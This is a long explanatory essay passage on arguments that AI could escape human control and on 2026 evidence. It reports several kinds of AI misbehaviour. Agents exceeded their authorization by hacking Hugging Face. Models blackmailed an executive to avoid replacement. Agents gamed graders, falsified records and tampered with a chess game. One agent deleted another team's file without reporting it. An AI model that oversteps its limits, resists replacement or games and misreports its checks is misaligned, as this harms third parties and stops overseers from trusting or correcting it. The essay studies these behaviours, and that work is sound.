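Thorstad thinks the cancer story assumes a machine that understands instructions very poorly. He asked GPT-4o, already far from the best language model available, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours. It refused, and explained that the point was to save lives and end suffering.

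This answers Russell's version of the story well, because today's models can clearly fill in the unspoken part of a request. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do as an agent, since writing a sentence in a chat involves no trade-off. Developers also still have to write scoring rules for training, and a bad rule can reward bad habits even in a model that fully understands its instructions.

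### A goal learned wrongly

Even with a perfect scoring rule, a system can learn the wrong aim. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. During training, collecting keys and opening chests went together, so an agent that valued keys for their own sake scored about as well as one that valued them only for opening chests. When the researchers put the agent in a setting with plenty of keys, it gathered keys and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were abundant. Chopping as fast as possible worked well there, but it destroyed the forest in other places.

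The scoring was not at fault in either case. Many different aims lead to the same behaviour in the situations that training covers, so the score cannot distinguish between them. The differences appear only when the situation changes. Developers could in principle look inside the model to see which aim it had learned, but they can read only part of what is there. They can also ask the model, but as Thorstad acknowledges, a system that aimed to disempower people would not further that aim by admitting it. If such a system helped to build its successors, they might inherit the flaw without anyone noticing.

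Thorstad nevertheless doubts that mislearned goals could be bad enough to cause a catastrophe. The key-collecting agent was a very simple program with almost no exposure to the world. A model trained on text from nearly every field of human knowledge can explain why hoarding keys misses the point, and he expects the range of possible errors to narrow as training becomes broader, much as it does in people. He also points out that a system can be misaligned without being dangerous, for example if it cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea. For the catastrophic argument to work, a system would have to give far too little weight to people losing control, or value something else so highly that it outweighed every opposing consideration.

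He is right that no toy example shows an error on that scale. But knowing what people intended is different from aiming at it. A con artist, for example, understands his victim's wishes very well without trying to fulfil them. Broad training improves a model's understanding, but developers are still working out how much it improves the model's aims.

### Good conduct that fails to carry over

Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, distinguishes two kinds of alignment in his essay *An Alien Mind* (September 2026). Goal alignment is whether an AI system tries to accomplish the task in front of it. Value alignment is whether it holds to a set of principles when instructions are unclear or conflict, or when someone is trying to lead it astray. He considers value alignment more important in the long run.

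Pachocki sees the fundamental challenge as generalisation, which is how what a system learned in training carries over to new situations. As models improve, they are given harder and less familiar work, so their circumstances differ more from their training. Those circumstances now also include other AI systems, which keep changing. Pachocki adds that a model must keep its values whether or not it believes people are watching. He says there is no satisfactory theory of generalisation and doubts that researchers will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

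Developers use two main methods to train models to behave well, and he describes a weakness in each.

One method is to reward good conduct while a model practises difficult tasks. A grader, usually another AI system, checks the model's actions against a written statement of how it should behave and adjusts the reward accordingly. Pachocki says this can work very well in the average case, but it depends on how many kinds of situation the graders cover and how well the model applies what it learned to other situations. He gives the example of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people, but they took other actions that were outside their task and against the spirit of what they had learned in other settings.

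The other method draws on what a model has already learned from human writing. Developers add texts that encourage good behaviour, or steer the model towards the part of its training material in which characters behave well. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* discusses a hypothesis about the opposite effect, that models trained on many texts about AI systems escaping human control learn to behave as those texts suggest an AI would. Pachocki worries that good character learned from texts may not survive if developers then train the model hard on very difficult objectives. Such training can teach it motivated reasoning, in which its thoughts still sound principled but justify whatever achieves the goal. He thinks this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model.

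A harmful instruction could affect an agent's behaviour beyond the task in the same way. Pachocki expects that a very capable agent trained and ordered to do harm will probably go further than the person directing it intended, because it generalises from the malice of the task. Misuse and misalignment would then be harder to distinguish. For example, a criminal's obedient tool might begin to bargain, deceive and blackmail for purposes of its own.

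Pachocki reports progress too, saying that GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's recent models, is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But he worries that alignment may not improve faster than ability. The Hugging Face case is also relevant to Thorstad's experiment with GPT-4o, because the models involved had learned what good conduct was and did not apply it. Still, a break-in is very far from the disempowerment of humanity. To connect the two, the argument needs a reason why a system with a slightly wrong aim would do something drastic.

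### Coffee, paperclips and self-preservation

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro proposed such a reason in 2008. He argued that advanced AI systems would have certain "basic drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Self-preservation was one of them. Russell makes the same point by noting that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. Almost any task gives the robot a reason to keep running until the task is done, so nobody has to program it to value its existence.

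Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into a general thesis. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with another aim. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that a few instrumental goals would help with a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists staying in operation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Later writers often group these goals under the term "power".

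The item about unchanged goals matters most for human control. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips can predict that changing this goal would lead to fewer paperclips. By its present standards, that is a reason to prevent the change. If developers discovered that a system had the wrong goal, the system might therefore have a reason to keep it. Bostrom allows for exceptions. For example, an agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises if others could verify the change and would trust it more as a result.

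Philosophers disagree about whether this part of the thesis is true. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals, because by the time an abandoned goal suffers, the agent no longer has that goal. But an agent that plans ahead can compare futures before its goal changes. If it ranks them by the number of paperclips they contain, it will rank a future in which it stops pursuing paperclips lower than one in which it continues.

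Bostrom combined instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a highly intelligent system could have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. There are a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a system that urgently wanted to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis implies that we can't assume a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would also be wise and kind.

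### The count behind the power-seeking theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves something close to the claim that most goals favour power, for a simplified kind of agent.

Suppose, for example, that an agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to a single outcome, Off, or stay on and choose between three others, A, B and C. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to rank the four outcomes from best to worst without ties, and each outcome comes first in six of them. The agent therefore does best by being switched off in six rankings, while in the other 18, or three quarters, it has to stay on to get the outcome it ranks first. If staying on gave the agent n outcomes to choose from instead of three, the proportion would be n/(n + 1), which is 99% when n is 99.

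The paper's proof swaps Off with A in every ranking that puts Off first. Each swap produces a ranking that puts A first, and no two rankings produce the same one, so rankings that favour switching off can't outnumber those that favour staying on. Swapping Off with B or C produces further rankings that favour staying on. Turner and colleagues apply this reasoning to agents that move through many situations and collect reward along the way. In their example, the video game Pac-Man, the game ends in one final state if a ghost catches the player, while a living player can still reach thousands of others. For most ways of assigning rewards to those states, a far-sighted player does best to avoid the ghost, even though most of these rewards have nothing to do with the game's real score.

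They define power similarly, as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals. If each outcome is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, an agent with only one outcome can expect 1/2, one that can choose the better of two can expect 2/3, and one that can choose the best of three can expect 3/4. More options mean more power in this sense, whatever the options are. However, the agent has to look ahead, because options that open up later are worth nothing to an agent that cares only about its next step.

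The theorems cover agents that act perfectly in fully visible worlds with a finite number of states, and real systems meet none of these conditions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extends the results to many imperfect decision procedures. The original authors also said that they did not yet formally understand when an agent that seeks power in their sense would disempower others, though they conjectured that it would tend to gather resources at others' expense.

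### Random goals and trained goals

Developers do not choose an AI system's goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward. Thorstad's criticism centres on the same point.

Thorstad imagines meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he assigns these outcomes the values 1, −100, −150 and −500. If the values were shuffled among the four outcomes, three quarters of the arrangements would give a crime the highest value, because three of the four outcomes are crimes. That doesn't mean he was lucky to turn out law-abiding, or that the next person has a 75% chance of being a criminal. His upbringing did not select his values at random, and adding more crimes to the list would raise the fraction without making him any more dangerous. Thorstad thinks the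 same holds for an AI system with a reasonable capacity to learn values and reasonably good training.

The count also depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Suppose the machine in the small example has a lamp that glows in one of four colours when the machine is off, and the machine can choose the colour. There are now four outcomes with the machine off and three with it on, so four sevenths of all rankings favour switching off, and the machine looks safe only because of the lamp. Thorstad makes this objection with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If most agents would enter Dreamland, the danger is easy to avert. If a sensible agent would instead treat all those states as much the same, we can learn little about what agents do by counting states.

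Gallow sets aside the point about training and grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent gets its desires at random. Even then, he finds little support for Bostrom's list. For any two acts in a single decision, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one, although with three or more options it is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. He also finds modest biases towards keeping one's present desires and towards acts that leave more choices for later, but no general bias towards survival, resources or greater intelligence. For example, if the agent's only desire is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources would only delay it. And keeping a new and disruptive agent alive may leave more to chance than ending its life would.

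The bias towards more choices produces the three quarters in the small example, so Gallow and Turner's group disagree less than they may seem to. Off is as likely to rank above A as below it, but staying on is the better bet because it is the first step towards A, B and C. Gallow denies that staying alive or seizing resources always keeps more choices open in this way. Getting rid of people, for instance, could leave an agent with fewer choices, since it would have nobody left to deal with.

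Both philosophers also object to Bostrom's inference that an agent will pursue something because it would help the agent achieve its goals. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many of his aims, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because it would take too much of his time. Thorstad could use the money in a bank, but he wouldn't rob it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He adds that defenders of the thesis also need to show that an agent would pursue so much power that everyone else loses theirs, a step they often skip. Many agents pursue some power, but very few pursue that much. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point about countries, which compete for power without destroying every rival, perhaps because they care at least a little about the people who live in rival countries.

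Christian Tarsney gives the best reply in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He agrees that we often can't predict what an agent will do by assuming it seeks power. Someone choosing between a fortune and a seat in parliament can't say which offers more power without knowing what the power is for, and many of an AI system's choices would be like that. But this difficulty fades as an agent gets close to absolute power, because control over nearly everything is at least as useful as any smaller share, whatever the agent's final goal. The usual drawbacks of seeking power would also matter less, since an agent that could take over quickly and safely would lose little time and run little risk. So the argument from instrumental goals predicts little about a system that can do no more than a person can, but it becomes more predictive for one with a real chance of taking over.

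Thorstad's remaining point, about training, seems right as a criticism of the theorems, because a count of possible goals is not an estimate of how likely a trained system is to have one of them. But the danger requires only that training produce one system that pursues a far-reaching aim and gives too little weight to people. The key-collecting agent and Pachocki's incident show two ways training can miss its target. The comparison with a well-brought-up man also assumes that AI training instils values as reliably as a good upbringing does, which is the point in dispute. Tarsney, who defends only the claim about power and not the whole argument for catastrophe, thinks it is still unclear whether training out undesirable tendencies will be hard.

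### Does a wish to dominate come from evolution?

In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, offered a more reassuring argument. Humans crave status and power because natural selection favoured ancestors who did. AI systems did not evolve this way, so Zador and LeCun saw no reason to expect them to want to dominate anyone, however intelligent they become. In their view, people who fear this are projecting human nature onto machines.

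This answers the fear of hateful machines like those in films, but not the argument from instrumental goals, which doesn't depend on AI systems craving power. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" for this reason. He observes that people fill in their tax returns every year, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so. They do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of other things they want. An AI system might resist being switched off for the same kind of reason. Turner and colleagues likewise present their theorems as an answer to the charge that people are projecting human traits onto machines, because the tendency they found comes from the structure of the available choices and would hold for an agent with no human traits.

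Another reply is that AI systems do evolve. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that they meet the three conditions for natural selection: they vary, some variants do better than others, and later systems inherit features from earlier ones. He expects competition to favour selfish systems. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets these minimal conditions but reject the conclusion. Unlike evolution in the wild, developers choose which systems to keep, and they can select for docility, as farmers and breeders did with domestic animals. Developers also copy ideas from one another and redesign systems from scratch, which has little equivalent in animal evolution. Boudry and Friederich do see a grave danger if AI systems ever "go feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision. Until then, they argue, the results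 of selection depend on the people doing the selecting.

Evolution could also influence AI in a third way, which gets less attention in this debate. Language models learn from an enormous amount of text by and about people, who did evolve, and that text is full of ambition, rivalry and self-defence. Pachocki notes that models can simulate facets of human behaviour. A model might therefore imitate a wish to survive without having evolved itself. It would presumably learn kindness and loyalty from the same texts.

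### Two meanings of intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think the whole argument fails to notice that its two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, Cannon's online post about their paper, sets out these premises. One is that superintelligence is possible and would be out of human control. The other is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, the ability to think well about anything. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. Müller and Cannon object that a machine with general intelligence could also think about its own goals, and might well conclude that paperclips are not worth the destruction of humanity.

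Bostrom had partly anticipated this. He used "intelligence" to mean instrumental reasoning, and deliberately left open whether a fully rational agent would also have to be moral. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about any pain he will feel in the future, unless it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. This may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning. In the same way, a machine could lack some deeper kind of wisdom and still be very good at strategy, persuasion and breaking into computers, which are the abilities that matter for escaping control.

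A defender of the argument can also accept that the machine reflects on its goals. The machine has to judge a goal by some standard, and if its standards are the ones it got from training, it may examine the goal carefully and still approve of it. It may also know what people consider right without being motivated to act on it. Müller and Cannon's objection would succeed if moral truths necessarily motivated anyone who understood them, but many philosophers doubt that they do, and relying on it would be rash.

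The reply supports a fairly weak claim, however. Bostrom's thesis is only that a highly intelligent system with a strange or harmful goal is possible. It gives no probability, and it is just as compatible with a superintelligence devoted to human welfare. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) makes the much stronger claim that superintelligence would very likely be goal-oriented and would very likely pursue the wrong goals. That claim needs evidence of what training does to a model's aims, which reasoning about all possible minds cannot provide.

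## Do present AI systems act against their developers' wishes?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI had meant each agent to work on a computer security exercise in isolation from the others.

The company let three outside researchers into its offices for six days to study what had happened. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which resulted from the visit, is probably the fullest public account of AI systems defying the people who run them.

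### The break-in

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the exercise. Each had to break into a practice program through one particular flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. The exercise's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the given flaw, which made the task impossible for many agents. Some of these agents looked for a way to cheat, noticed traces of other agents and started leaving them messages.

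About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board. By 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they reached private databases and code. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% took part. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never used the board, so we can't use the incident to estimate how often agents misbehave, but it suggests that few of those on the board held back once others had started.

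About 95% of the agents ran on one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. METR understands that this model was not trained to misbehave, as researchers sometimes do with models in order to study them. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI had switched off that model's usual filters against hacking because the exercise was about hacking. METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the steps.

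This was not a loss of control by the Singapore definition, because people eventually regained control. A clean-up on 6 July had erased an earlier message board, and agents were exchanging messages again within a day of the restart. Most of the attackers stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on the 13th. According to OpenAI, agents then compromised more of its own systems, up to 19 July. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that more capable systems might keep running outside their operators' computers, in networks that are hard to contain.

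### What the agents were after

OpenAI first reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR reached a slightly different and stranger conclusion.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate every flag without using the intended flaw. OpenAI had not set up a check on how they got their answers, so they could have handed in the flags on the first evening and passed. But they had read the paper describing the exercise and expected an automatic grader to check their methods. They spent days on ways to fool this grader, and hoped that Hugging Face held clues about how it worked.

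METR had AI analysts go through the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The analysts tagged 97 as wanting information about the grader or access to it, 89 as looking for solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. An agent could have several motives, but for about 60 of them, understanding the grader seemed to be the main one.

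The agents often knew they were exceeding their authorization. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept attacking but would not delete or reboot Hugging Face's machines. A third thought of emailing a real researcher to ask for access to some data, but worried that this would be manipulation. It consulted the board, where ethical objections ended the plan. As Pachocki noted, the agents did follow the rule against manipulation.

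Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the attempt. One agent volunteered for a risky experiment and got permission on condition that it would "accept permadeath". At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% did so at least once, in what appeared to be small trials. In every case where METR could see a motive, the agent was trying to deceive the automatic grader rather than a person.

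The investigation's counts are more reliable than its conclusions about the agents' motives. METR had about 1,300 records, most of them far too long for a person to read, so it relied on AI analysts running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. METR found that these analysts made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and it couldn't rule out that they had lied. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, agreed on its questions with METR and could remove confidential material, although METR says the report notes any important removals.

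### Other incidents

*OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have also escaped supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. METR had earlier documented dozens of smaller incidents across all the major AI companies.

*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models also attacked "real people and organizations" during security tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the UK government. Some of the agents invented human identities to deceive people, so agents do not always show the reluctance to manipulate seen at Hugging Face. Moody (2026), a technology writer, describes another case, in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki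 as a message board. One of their accounts copied the administrator's name, with a Cyrillic "е" in place of the Latin one.

### Staged tests

Incidents show what AI systems can do, but to measure how often they do it, researchers have to test many models repeatedly in the same situation. In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), a well-known early attempt, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%.

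Those numbers are not an estimate of how AI systems behave in offices. The scenario left the model few other options, and Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that presenting the affair alongside the planned replacement may have made blackmail unusually obvious. They knew of no such case in real use. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was probably in a test. A model that recognises a test may therefore behave much better in it than elsewhere.

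AI models can misbehave even when given an ordinary task, such as winning a game. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against a program they could not beat fairly. OpenAI's o3 model never won a game fairly, but it tampered with the game in 88% of its runs.

AISI tested newer models on cybersecurity exercises and counted as cheating any shortcut that the rules banned or that lay outside the task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its 475 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit to what they had tried, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

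The broadest comparison so far is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, across 20 models and 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent told to free up space on a shared system deleted a nine-gigabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

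| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI (SpaceX) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Two of the strongest models available, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, are near the top of this table, so more capable models do not necessarily cheat more. However, each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score only 4%.

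A low rate for an agent on its own is also weak evidence about how agents behave in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six leading models. Reward hacking means passing a task's checks while violating its intent. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted (94%), and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the others. Something similar may have happened at Hugging Face, although that incident was not a controlled experiment.

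### How far training helps

AISI concluded that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, including alignment training, and not just on how capable the model is, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. If so, better training should reduce cheating, and there is direct evidence that it can.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried several methods to improve the behaviour of older Claude models. They trained one model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Its own misconduct fell to about zero in a test that put it in fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from being tempted. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act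 and why. Training directly on cases resembling the test improved the model's score on that test but not its results in separate audits.

That last result is a reason for caution about every table of cheating rates, because a developer can lower a model's score by training it on similar cases without making it any more trustworthy elsewhere. Gray Swan's secrecy makes this harder, but a company can still train on its own scenarios that happen to be similar.

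New models do not always improve in every respect. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests. It took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention that something, such as a missing file, had blocked its work. OpenAI found that extra instructions in its coding agent greatly reduced these omissions. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model showed more signs of knowing when it was in a test. Given the results of the blackmail experiment, this is a reason to trust the model's good scores a little less.

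Jack Lindsey was more pessimistic in December 2026, in a statement of priorities for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of its models. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which found that some kinds of training carry over and others don't. But Lindsey was writing at the same company seven months later, and evidently did not think the better methods had solved the problem. Developers can clearly make models behave well in the situations they measure, but nobody had thought to measure the situation the Hugging Face agents were in.

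### The lesson of the signing apes

In the 1970s, several groups of psychologists taught apes to use signs. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and then "bird" near a swan. Some people took this for a new compound noun, but she may have been naming the water and the bird separately. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed videotapes of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that Nim had largely been copying his teachers' recent signs. As a result, the field lost much of its funding and confidence.

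Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, most of them at AISI, think that research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, risks the same fate as research on ape language. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they argue that it relies on striking anecdotes, often lacks proper control conditions, has no clear theory of what scheming is, and describes models in mental terms that the evidence doesn't justify. They add that many of the researchers already expected AI to be dangerous, much as the ape researchers had hoped apes could learn to talk.

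Much of this criticism applies to the blackmail experiment, but the 2026 evidence stands up to it better. Several hundred agents attacked a real company, which is more than an anecdote, and no script led them to do it. Vaid fixed the experiments' design in advance and in some of them changed only the label on a cheat, which is the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues were asking for. Another weakness is that human and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting cheats. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) addresses this with planted cheats that a program can detect automatically, so the count doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

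The complaint about generous interpretation still applies to claims about motives. METR did not have time to check its analysts' tags in detail, and an agent's written reasoning may not accurately describe what produced its actions. Words like "altruistic" and "collective" appear in METR's quotations and paraphrases of the agents' reasoning, but a model trained on a great deal of human writing would use such words regardless of what was happening inside it. Moody objects to "rogue" for similar reasons, calling it an anthropomorphism that is great for headlines but obscures the important issues.

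The Washoe finding, though, depended entirely on interpretation, because her signs were of interest only if she meant "water bird". The break-in at Hugging Face happened whatever the agents intended.

The demand for a theory remains largely unmet. AISI counts banned shortcuts in security exercises and Gray Swan counts cheating in ordinary tasks, so their percentages can't be compared. Neither measures scheming as Summerfield and colleagues meant it, which requires a hidden goal as well as bad conduct.

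### Error, excess or opposition

The agent that deleted another team's file may have misjudged whether anyone needed it. Some misconduct is probably this kind of mistake. AISI accepts that models may have misunderstood what was allowed, because those that admitted to an action often described it as permitted. Clearer instructions might prevent such misunderstandings, but they would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, where agents wrote down that they were exceeding their instructions and carried on.

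Excessive pursuit of an assigned task explains the attack much better than a desire for power does. OpenAI had told the agents to get a flag, and they believed that a grader stood in their way, so they used other people's computers to try to get past it. The agent that organised much of the board's work seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face once its helpers found nothing there relevant to the exercise, whereas an intruder that wanted power for its own sake would have had reasons to stay.

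Ordinary users also often complain that agents do more than they were asked. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier put 43% of them under "overeagerness" and 7% under unauthorised access, and rated 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified these reports, and they don't show how often agents misbehave, because people rarely post when their agent behaves well.

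The agents that sacrificed their own runs are harder to explain this way, since they failed their own task to help others cheat on theirs. One researcher pointed out to METR that OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate in some settings, and the habit may have spread to ones where it was unwelcome. Vaid also found that cheating continues after the task that prompted it. On a new problem with no record of earlier work, 70% of agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. Agents therefore seem to carry a disposition from one task to the next, though only a disposition to cheat on tasks.

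A system with a lasting aim opposed to people would pursue it even when no task called for it, and would hide it from people as well as from graders. METR reported no sign of this in the agents' reasoning. That is only weak evidence that the agents had no such aim, because a system with a hidden aim would have reason not to write it down, and the AI analysts might have missed it or kept quiet about it.

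Going too far in pursuit of a task could be dangerous enough without any such aim. The argument from instrumental goals requires only a system that gives too little weight to whoever is in its way, as Hugging Face was for some days in July. But this kind of excess is easier to manage than a lasting aim, because tasks end and developers can change them. To tell whether a more lasting aim is behind the excess, researchers would have to trace the conduct back to the training that produced it. METR has urged companies to let independent investigators do this after serious incidents, but its agreement with OpenAI left that question out.

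## How much of AI development do AI systems already do?

In March 2026, AI systems at Anthropic completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision. By August they were completing 26%. People did the rest themselves or directed the AI more closely. Chan and colleagues take these figures from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September.

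In automated AI research, AI systems design, train and test AI instead of people. This matters to the argument about losing control because it could shorten the time people have to notice a problem. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that divides the work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the research, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. AI systems do far more in some phases than in others.

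### Writing code

AI has taken over the largest share of the coding. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before the company released a preview of its coding agent in February 2025. Google has told METR that it uses AI in almost all work that involves writing code, though to varying degrees.

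The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The article's introduction uses a slightly different baseline, 2021 to 2025, which includes a year when output had already begun to climb. Favaro and Clark say the increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Many of their colleagues thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

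Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would never have given anyone that job, so the fixes were useful but didn't save it four years of work.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, nevertheless argues from the eightfold rise in code that coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive (Kwa 2026), though others at METR disagree. Suppose a researcher spends half of each day coding and half on other work, and every project needs the two in fixed proportion. If AI made coding instant, the researcher would have twice as much time for the other work and could finish at most twice as many projects, with twice as much code. Eight times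 as much code is impossible on these assumptions, so at least one of them must be wrong.

Kwa assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, which would mean that researchers really are getting much more done. A reader commenting on Kwa's note offered a less flattering explanation based on their own team, which now tests more product ideas in code because testing takes little effort, but finds good ones about as often as before.

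Faster coding has also shifted delays to code review. Anthropic found that its engineers could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it, so an automated reviewer now reads every proposed change first. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes, the reviewer caught about a third of the bugs that had caused past incidents on the company's website.

### Running experiments

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

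Favaro and Clark warn that these multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code is, and that nobody should read them as a speed-up of real training. Comparing the models with each other and with the person is more informative. It shows that AI is now far better than people at this kind of task, where someone else has set the goal and a computer can measure progress every few minutes.

AI systems also handle some messier work. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time and found that an obscure debugging option was causing the crashes. This took about two hours, when it would normally take two or three days. At OpenAI, researchers ask colleagues for technical help less often than they used to, and one team has stopped holding office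 hours for troubleshooting.

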